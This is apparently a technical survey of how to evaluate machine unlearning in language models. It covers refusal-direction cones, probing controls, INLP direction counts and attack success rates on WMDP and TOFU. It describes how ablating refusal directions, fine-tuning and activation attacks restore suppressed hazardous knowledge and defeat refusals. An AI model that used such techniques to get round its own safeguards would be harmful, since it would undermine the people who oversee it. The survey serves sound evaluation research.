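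Xiang and colleagues also found signs of a shared block in their multilingual version of TOFU. Unlearning mainly changed the later layers and left the early and middle ones largely as they were, including how they matched questions across languages. The activations moved somewhere new rather than returning to those of a model that had never learned about the invented authors. We would expect this if unlearning adds something that hides the facts, although activations could also move for other reasons. One direction per layer reversed much of the suppression after gradient ascent and NPO as well as after DPO, so quite different training objectives may create similar blocks.

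### Cones of refusal directions

Refusal is the best-studied case of several mechanisms holding back a capability. They block the model's answers without removing any of its knowledge.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for cones of directions that control refusal. A cone consists of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

of n orthogonal directions b₁, …, bₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Every direction in the cone should make the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when ablated. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

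Larger models seem to support cones with more dimensions. In the Qwen family, more of the directions failed as the cone's dimension increased, and failures rose faster in the smaller models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room, since the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one. If that is right, the cone's dimension partly measures the model's width rather than the number of its mechanisms.

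A single direction could also produce a whole cone. Let

u = (b₁ + … + bₙ)/√n,

where each b has length one. Any direction of length one in the cone has coordinates that are not negative and add up to at least 1, so its component along u is at least 1/√n. In five dimensions, that is 0.45. If this much of u is enough to trigger refusal, every direction in the cone will work when added, although the model responds only to u.

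Ablation is a stricter test. If the refusal signal lies along a single direction u, ablating a direction with component c along u removes a share c² of the signal. That share is only a fifth for each of the five basis directions, but it averages 71% for directions drawn evenly from the cone. On the single-direction account, the basis directions, which form the edges of the cone, should therefore work worst. Wollschläger and colleagues did find that these tend to fail first, so a five-dimensional cone does not prove that there are five mechanisms.

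### Independent refusal directions

The representationally independent directions, which stay equally prominent when one of the others is ablated, are better evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating each additional direction made the model answer more harmful requests. Ablating four together had a larger effect than ablating the standard refusal direction, and ablating more added little. Ablating several standard directions from different layers did not help, so the gain did not come just from removing more of the activation.

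This pattern fits mechanisms whose effects add up. The first ablation would have had no effect if the other mechanisms were complete backups, and it would have removed refusal entirely if refusal had needed every mechanism. Each new direction was also weaker than the ones before it. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest this may be because the model has only a few independent mechanisms, or because the search gets harder when each new direction has to be independent of all the earlier ones. They cannot rule out other regions of the activation space that control refusal, so the number found is a lower bound.

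The count also depends on the kind of intervention. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived directions from 11 categories of refusal, such as declining a dangerous request or one with missing information. Most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly orthogonal. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the models worded their refusals. They conclude that the directions act as a single control. But at the strengths they report, most of the directions made the models refuse almost everything, so differences between the directions would have been hard to detect.

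When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused 30% to 50% of the requests in several other categories, including requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Ablating a single direction built from all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful requests, depending on the model, whereas ablating most directions from one category stopped fewer than a quarter. So the categories share a large common component, alongside smaller ones. The three models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues do not assume that much larger models work the same way.

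### Parts and backups

Counting smaller parts gives very different numbers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) splits one model's refusal direction into features and finds that exactly one accounts for the direction's causal effect, by producing the token that opens a refusal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that 28% to 48% of the components before the steering layer are enough to reproduce most of the effect of steering toward refusal. In two of its four models, the remaining components alone could produce 18% and 35% of the effect, which suggests some redundancy.

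Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found direct signs of backups. They looked for features whose ablation makes a model answer harmful requests, and identified 110 in a Llama model and 2,538 in a Gemma model. Of these, 77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on those requests. Llama answered about 600 of 861 requests when all the identified features were ablated, but 372 when they ablated only the active ones. For Gemma, the number fell from about 280 to 103. Ablating the active features apparently activates some of the inactive ones, which then sustain refusal.

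It is less clear what these backups do. In Llama, most of those that switched on responded to the marker that begins every text, and nearly a third seemed to concern punctuation or programming. The exact numbers mean little, because tools that split a model's activity into features share only about 30% of their features when trained on the same data from different random starting points.

### What the number of mechanisms says about depth

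When a single mechanism restores nearly all of a capability, as with RMU on Zephyr and LUNAR on the invented contracts, that is good evidence that the suppression is shallow. Finding several mechanisms does not necessarily mean that the unlearning is deeper, because a model can have four independent refusal directions and still retain all the knowledge it withholds.

The number of mechanisms and the gap recovered after disabling them therefore measure different things. A model with four mechanisms might regain the whole capability once all four are disabled, while a model with one mechanism might regain only half. If its mechanisms back each other up, the first model is harder to unlock, but it has lost nothing, whereas the second may have lost some of the knowledge. A useful report would give both numbers, along with how hard the evaluator searched, because an undiscovered mechanism looks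 the same as removed knowledge. With RMU, for example, nearly 30% of the biology gap seemed unrecoverable until Łucki and colleagues allowed the direction to vary between layers.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show the same problem in a network small enough to trace fully. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, and they trained it to stop reporting one of the features. They measured how often the output for that feature was higher when the feature was present than when it was absent, where 0.5 is chance. With the compressing half of the network frozen, suppression lowered this measure from 0.85 to 0.50. Restoring only the output's bias, which acts as a threshold, brought it back to 0.82, so this one number had hidden most of the signal.

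When training could also change the compressing half, restoring the bias left the measure at chance, and a simple probe found almost no trace of the feature. A more flexible probe still detected it, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.93 before suppression, but dropped to chance when Samanta and colleagues added a little noise. Training had weakened the signal without erasing it. An evaluator who only restored the bias and ran the simple probe would have found no mechanism to disable and might have concluded that the feature was gone.

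## Probing accuracy and the number of directions a probe can find

A probe reads the activations directly, so it can detect knowledge even when nobody has found the mechanism that hides it. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and outputs yes if the result is positive. If such a probe can distinguish true statements about an author the model was meant to forget from false ones, including statements not in its training data, the activations carry some information about that author.

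But the model may not use that information. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) shows this with Pythia-70M, a small open model that can recite the MIT software license from its opening words. Rupa and Andy trained a linear probe to distinguish texts the model has memorized from paraphrases it has not, and tested the probe on a text left out of the probe's training set. They then subtracted the accuracy of a second probe, which distinguishes two sets of unmemorized paraphrases, from the accuracy of the first. The difference was 0.643 at the layer with the strongest signal. Ablating the first probe's direction at that layer reduced the difference to 0.161, but the model still recited the texts, with each token at most 11% less likely on average. Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction that reveals memorization is separate from whatever produces the recitation. However, they ablated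 the direction at only one layer, and later layers partly rebuilt the signal, so the model may still have used the signal in those layers.

### Controls

A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones, if it is trained on 4,097 or fewer examples. TOFU's largest forget set has only 400 questions, so a probe's accuracy is informative only on examples it was not trained on. Evaluators should compare that accuracy with the accuracy of the same probe trained on shuffled labels.

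Shuffling the labels as a check matters most when there are few examples. Rupa and Andy had seven texts for Pythia. When they shuffled the labels and took the best of five layers, the probe still scored 0.929 or more about one time in twenty. After four published unlearning methods, the probe scored between 0.857 and 0.929 at the last layer. Chance scores are lower at a single layer than at the best of five, but these scores are still weak evidence that the methods left the signal intact.

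These scores count a probe that is consistently wrong as a good one, because anyone can reverse its answers. Rupa and Andy's unlearning method trains the model to make memorized texts and paraphrases look alike along the probe's direction. A new probe on the resulting model had an accuracy of 0.000 at the last layer. Reversing every answer gives 1.000, so an auditor who took the 0.000 for complete erasure would be wrong.

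A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than the knowledge being tested. On Mistral-7B, a probe that distinguished two sets of unmemorized paraphrases reached an accuracy of about 0.8 in the middle layers. Subtracting that accuracy as a baseline still leaves some irrelevant signal. In a Pythia model with random weights, which cannot have memorized anything, the remaining difference averaged 0.188 across layers, compared with 0.323 in the trained model.

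Testing on held-out facts guards against a probe that learns the answers from its own training set. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) applies a strict version of this test to a model fine-tuned on an artificial grammar with some of its original rules removed. The probe learns to read grammatical symbols from sentences that follow the remaining rules, and is tested only on the missing ones. High accuracy shows that the model still represents the missing rules in the same way as the others. Low accuracy is ambiguous, because the model might have lost the missing rules or might represent them differently.

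The most important control for unlearning is a reference model that never saw the forgotten data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tests image classifiers that had to forget one of ten classes. The probe is a new final layer trained on labeled images from all ten. In the reference model, it reached 45.1% accuracy on the forgotten class, compared with about 10% for guessing, because general visual features are enough to recognize many of the images once the probe has been trained with labels. So only accuracy above 45.1% is evidence that an unlearned model has kept information about the class.

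Rupa and Andy trained a tiny network that had memorized nine strings to imitate a reference model that had never memorized them. The probability of the memorized strings fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, but the probe's best accuracy fell only from 1.000 to 0.922. Its best accuracy on the reference model was 0.661, so the trained network kept 77% of its original excess over the reference model.

### Recent audits

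Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measured how much information about the forget set survives unlearning on TOFU. They trained one linear probe on the original model's activations and another on the unlearned model's. Both predict whether a text belongs to the forget set, and a penalty pushes them to give the same prediction for every text. Anything they can predict under that constraint comes from information that both models share. Goel and colleagues call this shared information residual knowledge, and they call information found only in the original model unlearned knowledge. The results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters were as follows:

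| Method | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Reference model | – | 0.002 |

SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. On a balanced test, a probe would gain 0.41 bits by being right about 86% of the time and 0.08 bits by being right about two thirds of the time. The reference model scored near zero, which suggests that the probes were not just picking up differences between the texts. The ranking was the same for Gemma and Qwen models, and models with more residual knowledge also tended to be easier to attack, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71.

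The individual numbers are less reliable than the ranking. By definition, the two columns should add up to the information in the original model, which is the same for every method. Yet the sums range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU, so estimation errors could explain part of the differences between methods. The probes also test only whether the model recognizes a text as part of the forget set. A model might recognize an author's name without being able to recall any facts about the author.

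RMU is much less robust to a stronger, generative probe than it seemed under linear probes, which chose among the four options of WMDP questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* describes the generative probe, a copy of the model's output layer attached to an earlier layer and trained to write out the answers to 80% of the forget-set questions. It is then tested on the rest. Under this probe, RMU leaked more than NPO and SimNPO, although its multiple-choice score was about ten points lower than theirs. This fits the ablation results, in which most of the knowledge that RMU seemed to remove came back.

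A generative probe can learn a lot from its own training. Zephyr-7B's output layer has more than 100 million weights, and training on some questions from a forget set can help a model guess the answers to others. Running the same probe on a reference model would show how much of the apparent leakage comes from that training.

The third audit concerns image classifiers and finds that unlearning can leave too little information as well as too much. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, removed 20 of the 100 classes in an image collection and compared eight unlearning methods with retraining. They define a feature as a pattern of responses across images that they can identify in independently trained copies of a model. For each feature of the reference models, they find the best match in the unlearned models and convert it into a penalty d,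 which is 0 for a good match and 1 for none. If w is the feature's strength, the overall mismatch is

D = √(Σw²d² / Σw²).

On the forgotten images, no method closely reproduced the reference models' features. Some methods left the features almost as they were before unlearning, while others changed them considerably without bringing them closer to the reference models'. Dolgova and colleagues then trained a new final layer on the retain set and half of the forget set. The less closely a method's features matched the reference models', the more its accuracy on the forgotten images tended to differ from the reference models' accuracy, in some cases higher and in others lower.

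Unlearning also damaged features unrelated to the forgotten classes. With a new final layer for identifying flowers, the reference models scored 90.3%, while models treated with the eight unlearning methods scored between 75.5% and 89.7%. Dolgova and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy on new tasks by restoring missing reference features to models treated with one of the methods. Adding random features did not have this effect. Probing accuracy should therefore match the reference model's score rather than be as low as possible.

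### Fit, erase, refit, count

The obvious way to count directions with probes is to train a probe, erase its direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe fails. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this procedure as iterative null-space projection (INLP). Its purpose was to remove information such as gender from text representations, not to measure unlearning. Each round erases the direction given by the probe's weights, so each new probe is orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

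Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, a set of word vectors. A linear probe could initially separate male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They inferred that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". If that were right, the same procedure could count the directions that carry a suppressed capability.

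Rupa and Andy found that four rounds brought the probe's accuracy on the memorization signal in Pythia below 0.55. In their tiny network, after a weight edit had stopped the recitation, 30 rounds at every layer reduced accuracy only to 0.656. Those rounds also damaged the network, more than quadrupling its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text.

Other work suggests that most of these rounds are unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection hides gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. *LEACE* (2023) explains why. It proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. (This holds for any convex loss, which includes the usual training objectives for probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that a linear score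 can still rank examples better than chance.)

With a yes-or-no label, only one vector separates the two averages. Call it δ, and let μ be the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. If Σ is invertible, LEACE replaces h with

h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

This edit makes each class's average activation equal in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. One edit is therefore enough to hide any yes-or-no label from linear probes, however many rounds INLP needs. With k classes, the edit removes at most k − 1 directions.

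### One concept, two counts

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that the number of rounds can change when the concept does not. Let S and N be independent random numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of S, so N is irrelevant. The activation consists of two numbers,

(S + aN, N),

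where a determines how much of N is mixed into the first one.

If a = 0, the activation is (S, N). The best linear probe uses the direction (1, 0). Erasing that direction leaves only N, which contains no information about the label, so the count is one.

If a = 1, the activation is (S + N, N). The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which recovers S exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). Erasing that direction gives

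(S + N, N) − (S/2)(1, −1) = (N + S/2, N + S/2).

N + S/2 still has a correlation with S of 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45, so a second probe can predict the label correctly about 65% of the time. Erasing that probe's direction, (1, 1), leaves nothing, so the count is two.

Yet one dimension carries the concept in both cases. Adding or subtracting the second number converts either activation into the other, so both contain the same information. A network's next layer could do this conversion, so two networks could give identical outputs and still have different counts.

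The extra round comes from the way INLP erases. The average activations of the two classes differ along (1, 0), but INLP subtracts a multiple of the probe's direction, (1, −1). LEACE subtracts S times (1, 0) instead, which leaves (N, N) and finishes in one step. For other values of a, the first probe's direction is (1, −a), and the correlation between S and what remains is

|a| / √(a² + (1 + a²)²).

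This is zero only when a = 0 and is largest when |a| = 1. Jin and colleagues prove that least-squares probes, with or without the standard penalty on large weights, give a count of two for every other value of a.

The discrepancy can be much larger in higher dimensions. In an eight-dimensional example whose concept has two dimensions, the count was two in the original coordinates. After Jin and colleagues mixed the coordinates, the count was eight in all 200 trials.

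### Finite samples

The proof assumes unlimited data and a procedure that stops only when no correlation remains. Jin and colleagues also tested a practical version in which the label is an angle. The probe predicts the angle's sine and cosine, so the concept has two dimensions and each round removes two directions. The other two dimensions are noise, mixed in with weight a as before. A round counts if the probe explains at least 10% of the variation in held-out data and its average error is no more than 80 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing.

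With 4,000 examples, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs when a was 0. It also did so when a was 0.25, because what remained was too weak to pass the threshold. For each of five values of a from 0.5 to 2, at least two rounds counted in all 20 runs.

At a = 1, an average of 5.75 rounds counted, although two runs reached the limit of eight before finishing. Each round removes two directions and the space has only four dimensions, so the count was not the number of separate directions. This can happen because the procedure erases directions one after another, and later rounds can return to directions it has already removed.

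Small samples can make the count too low or too high. With 1,000 examples and a = 1, a second round counted in only 15 of 20 runs. With 500 examples and a = 0, a second round counted in 9 of 20 runs, although the first round should have removed everything.

Jin and colleagues found the same sensitivity in V-JEPA 2, a video model, using probes that detect whether a hand is touching something. They transformed the model's activations with invertible mixings, which preserve all the information. Before any erasure, the probes scored 0.822 with or without the mixing (0.5 is chance). After ten rounds of erasure, they scored 0.665 on the original activations and 0.776 on the mixed ones. In a separate test, 20 rotations of the activations made no difference, because rotations preserve angles and lengths.

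### Five meanings of dimension

Jin and colleagues distinguish several quantities that researchers have called the dimension of a concept. The table gives each quantity's value in the example with S and N.

| Quantity | Meaning | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Number of hidden variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Fewest linear combinations of the activations that keep everything they reveal about the label | 1 | 1 |
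| Cross-covariance rank | Number of independent directions along which the average activation varies with the label | 1 | 1 |
| Linear guarding rank | Smallest rank of a linear edit that hides the label from a stated kind of probe | 1 | 1 |
| Iterative erasure count | Number of rounds before the probe fails | 1 | 2 |

Only the last depends on a, and it is the one INLP reports. Jin and colleagues accept it as a description of how a particular procedure behaves on a particular set of activations, but they ask researchers to state everything that affects it, including the type of probe, its penalty on large weights, the sample, the stopping rule and the metric.

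The metric determines which directions are perpendicular. INLP uses ordinary geometry, in which w and v are perpendicular if wᵀv = 0. More generally, we can choose a matrix G and call them perpendicular if wᵀGv = 0. Suppose an invertible matrix A converts activations X into Z = XA, with one activation per row. A probe with weights w on X makes the same predictions as one with weights A⁻¹w on Z. Jin and colleagues prove that the count stays the same if we also replace G with AᵀGA and convert the probe's penalty in the same way, which they call transporting the metric.

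The covariance matrix of the activations is a convenient choice for G because it changes in exactly this way when we recompute it from Z. With this choice, the count in the example is one for every value of a. Jin and colleagues stress that many other metrics would also work, and that there is no reason to treat this one as the natural metric for a concept.

This metric also makes counting mostly pointless. With a least-squares probe and a yes-or-no label, the first erasure is the same as LEACE's, so no second probe can succeed unless sampling error leaves something behind. The count is then one whenever a linear probe finds anything, whether the model stores the fact once or in twenty places.

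### Before and after unlearning

Suppose an INLP count falls from 40 before unlearning to 10 after it. The model may have lost some of the knowledge, but unlearning may also have stretched or mixed its activations. RMU, for instance, makes activation vectors on hazardous questions much longer. The count could also rise without the model gaining any knowledge.

Transporting the metric would solve this if unlearning changed the activations by an invertible linear map. In practice the change is partly nonlinear, and if unlearning has erased something, no map can recover the old activations from the new ones. Computing the covariance separately for each model is a reasonable approximation, but it needs a lot of data. For 4,096-dimensional activations, the covariance matrix is invertible only with more than 4,096 examples, and the proof does not cover the usual workarounds.

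Even with an invertible matrix, a small sample can make one direction look like several. Jin and colleagues created a label that depended on one of 1,024 dimensions and erased it using an estimate of δ. A new probe then scored 0.881 when the estimate came from 100 examples, and still scored 0.572 when it came from 8,000. Rupa and Andy's four directions came from only seven texts and their paraphrases, so some of them may be due to sampling error.

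Probing accuracy on held-out facts, compared with the reference model's, is therefore a better measure of what survives unlearning than the number of directions. An evaluator who still wants a count should use the same texts, probe and stopping rule for the original, unlearned and reference models. The evaluator could also apply a few known invertible mixings to the original model's activations and count again. If those change the count by as much as unlearning did, the difference in counts between the models is weak evidence of what the unlearned one has lost.

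## Attack success rates and how far different attacks overlap

A probe can show that a model's activations still contain information about the forget set, but not whether anyone could get the model to use it, which attacks test directly. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an elicitation method produces the behavior. On a multiple-choice test such as WMDP-Bio, researchers usually report the model's accuracy under the attack instead.

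The same results can give very different success rates, depending on how they are summarized. Suppose three attacks on 100 unlearned facts recover 10, 20 and 40 of them. The average success rate is 23%, and the best attack's is 40%. The share of facts recovered by at least one attack is between 40% and 70%, depending on how far the attacks overlap. Researchers may also repeat one attack k times and count a fact as recovered if any of the k answers reveals it.

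Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that comparing attack success rates measured in different ways is misleading. They re-examined a study that reported success rates on harmful requests of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, and the older one had only one. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1% and k = 392, that is 98%. In their own test, repeating each request 50 times without any attack got a Llama 2 model to comply with 83% of the requests.

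Scoring errors can also create differences in measured success rates. If the judge accepts a share t of real successes and a share f of failures, a true rate α is measured as tα + f(1 − α). In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Unlearned models often write half-coherent answers, so a judge may well make different errors on their answers than on the original model's.

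No version of the attack success rate measures the number of routes to the capability. An attack with a 40% success rate might be the only one that works or one of twenty. The rate is also a lower bound on what someone could get out of the model, because a better attack might recover more.

### Asking the same question many times

Chatbots usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can get different answers. Most unlearning tests look only at the answer built from the likeliest token at each step. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, instead drew 200 answers to each forget-set question and estimated how much the most revealing of k answers would give away. If c of n answers reveal a fact, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one of the c is

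1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

A fact that appears in only 2 of 200 answers has a 54% chance of appearing among 64.

The table shows the results on TOFU with a small Llama model. Each figure is the expected share of questions for which at least one of the k answers implies the correct answer.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
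| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Reference model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

The reference model's score rises almost as much as NPO's, because a model can guess many answers correctly in 128 attempts. A fairer measure divides the unlearned model's lead over the reference model by the original model's lead over it. For NPO, this ratio is 0.31 with one answer and 0.47 with 128. Repeated sampling therefore reveals more retained knowledge, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

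RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples the model's answers and trains it not to give the ones that leak. The resulting model scores 0.041, far below the reference model's 0.622, so it does not behave like one that never saw the data. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) reports that one version of its method matches the reference model's curve, which is better evidence of removal than a curve near zero.

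Sampling can also give an upper bound on the probability that the next answer leaks, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes. If none of 200 answers to a question leaks, the usual binomial bound puts that probability at no more than 1.5%, with 95% confidence. But at 1.5% per answer, another 128 answers would still have an 85% chance of including a leak. The bound also applies only to that question, asked in that way, and doesn't cover other routes.

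### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

To see how far attacks overlap, researchers have to run many of them on the same models. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints from each method at even intervals during training and added a published model treated with TAR, for a total of 65 models.

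Each model underwent eleven attacks. Five changed only the input text, two disturbed the model's internal representations, and four changed its weights through pruning or further training. Each attack had to make the same change for every question, which left less room for the attack itself to supply the answers to particular questions.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio for each method's best checkpoint. The last column scores conversation, which requires the model to write fluently. The four methods new here (RMU + LAT, RepNoise, RR and PB&J) all work by altering activations.

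| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best change to activations or weights | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
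| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

These results are the main argument against counting only input routes. For GradDiff, the best input attack recovers 0.04 of the gap, while the best change to activations or weights recovers 0.93. For RMU, the figures are 0.18 and 0.70. No input attack in the table recovers a third of the gap for any method. At a threshold of 0.5, an evaluator limited to input attacks would therefore count no routes for any of the eight methods and call them all deeply unlearned. With access to the model's internals, the evaluator would find at least one route for every method except TAR.

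Evaluators often have access only to a model's inputs and outputs. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can send questions and read answers but not see inside the model. That assumption is reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the column for input attacks is the relevant one, but poor for a model whose weights anyone can download. Testing under that assumption is also a poor way to find out what unlearning has done to a model.

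The comparison has some weaknesses. Further training, the most effective kind of attack, can teach a model new knowledge as well as reveal what it retained. Che and colleagues undid most of the unlearning methods within 16 training steps, so the model is unlikely to have relearned the whole field, but they had no reference model to confirm this. They also left out translation attacks after early trials failed, and so probably missed routes like the language leaks in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*.

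*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a Llama 3 model that had unlearned facts about 30 public figures by gradient ascent. Its answers contained 27% of the words in the correct answers, down from 79% before unlearning. Adding instructions or examples to the questions lowered the figure to 16% or less. Inputs found by automated search raised it to about 42%, and changing the activations raised it to 54%. An attack can evidently fail by confusing the model, so a low success rate does not always mean the route is closed.

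### Which attacks rise and fall together

Che and colleagues tabulated the rise in WMDP-Bio accuracy that each attack caused in each of the 65 models. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of attacks that account for most of the variation between models. They gave more weight to models with a better balance of forgetting and general ability. Three components explained 89% of the variation, which they take as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

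The input attacks overlapped most, with correlations between their results ranging from 0.78 to 0.97 across the 65 models. Attacks on activations and weights had weaker and more varied correlations, both with each other and with the input attacks. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by similarity, those with similar algorithms tended to group together. However, pruning and further training on unrelated text behaved like the simpler input attacks, which search without the model's gradients. Training on biology papers differed from the other attacks, and two versions of it differed from each other more than the input attacks differed from attacks on activations.

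If attacks overlap, the results of some should predict the results of others. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict how well the strongest input attack would do. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were input attacks, and 0.83 when some were input attacks and others changed activations or weights. Using a mixture did not improve predictions of how well input attacks did on average, perhaps because input attacks are so similar that any one of them already predicts the others well.

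A stricter test used an input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Only the institute's authors knew how the attack worked. Its results correlated less with those of the other attacks, but pruning and training on unrelated text still predicted them to some extent. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the institute's attack on 60 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the original five input attacks on 64. Evaluators could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown input attack might achieve, though not as a guarantee.

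The predictions were less accurate on the institute's own biology evaluation. Success on WMDP-Bio was a poor guide to performance there, so the pattern of overlap may be specific to one set of questions.

### An effective number of attacks

The participation ratio, which can show how far the effects of steering vectors overlap, can do the same for attacks. The calculation starts from the matrix of correlations between the attacks. Its eigenvalues λ measure how much variation lies along each of a set of uncorrelated patterns, and the effective number of attacks is

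(Σλ)² / Σλ².

The ratio is 1 when all the attacks rise and fall together, because one eigenvalue holds all the variation, and n when n attacks are uncorrelated, because all the eigenvalues are 1. If eleven attacks have eigenvalues of 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and six zeros, the ratio gives an effective number of 11²/(25 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 121/37, or about 3.3.

Che and colleagues did not report this effective number, but their results limit its range. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared correlations in the matrix, so for the five input attacks, whose correlations are between 0.78 and 0.97, the effective number must be between 1.05 and 1.46. An evaluator therefore learns little more from running all five than from running one. For all eleven attacks, three components account for 89% of the variation, so the effective number could be between 1.3 and 3.8.

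The choice of formula changes the result a little. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes an entropy-based alternative that is never smaller than the participation ratio. For the eigenvalues in the example, it gives 3.9 instead of 3.3. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the two can differ more when many small eigenvalues remain, because the entropy formula gives these more weight.

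The choice between correlations and raw rises in accuracy matters more. Suppose eleven attacks are uncorrelated, and one attack's results vary between models with a standard deviation of 15 points while the other ten vary by 3 points. The effective number is 11 when calculated from correlations but only 1.9 from raw rises, because the first attack accounts for most of the variation. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which applies the participation ratio to 15 survey answers, uses correlations to avoid this problem. Che and colleagues' components describe raw rises, and fine-tuning produced much larger rises than the input attacks did, so it probably had a large influence on the 89%.

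Small samples also make the number too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for a grid with P rows and Q columns:

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true.

With 65 models and 11 attacks, the measured value could not exceed about 9.4, however many different kinds of attack exist. A measured value of 3.3 would correspond to a true value of about 5. This correction is only a rough guide because it assumes large random samples, and researchers choose attacks because they are well known. Like the estimates of unseen question forms, it also cannot include kinds of attack that nobody tried.

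### Why this is not a count of mechanisms

Even a perfect estimate of the effective number would describe only differences between models, so it would not show how many mechanisms exist inside any one of them. For example, an attack that restored exactly 30 points in every model would not vary between models, so the analysis would not count it, even though it would be an open route in all 65.

Attacks can also appear to overlap because some models have more to recover than others. Every attack can restore little in an early checkpoint that has lost five points, and much more in a later one that has lost 40. Suppose two attacks independently recover half the gap on average, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the gap averages 25 points with a standard deviation of 14, the rises they cause will still have a correlation of 0.60. Using the fraction of the gap recovered instead of the raw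 rise would remove this effect, at least where the gap is large enough to measure reliably. Che and colleagues' 65 models are also far from independent, since nearly all of them come in sets of eight from the same training run.

The opposite error is also possible. Two attacks may depend on the same mechanism but have a low correlation because one often fails for an unrelated reason, such as its search getting stuck.

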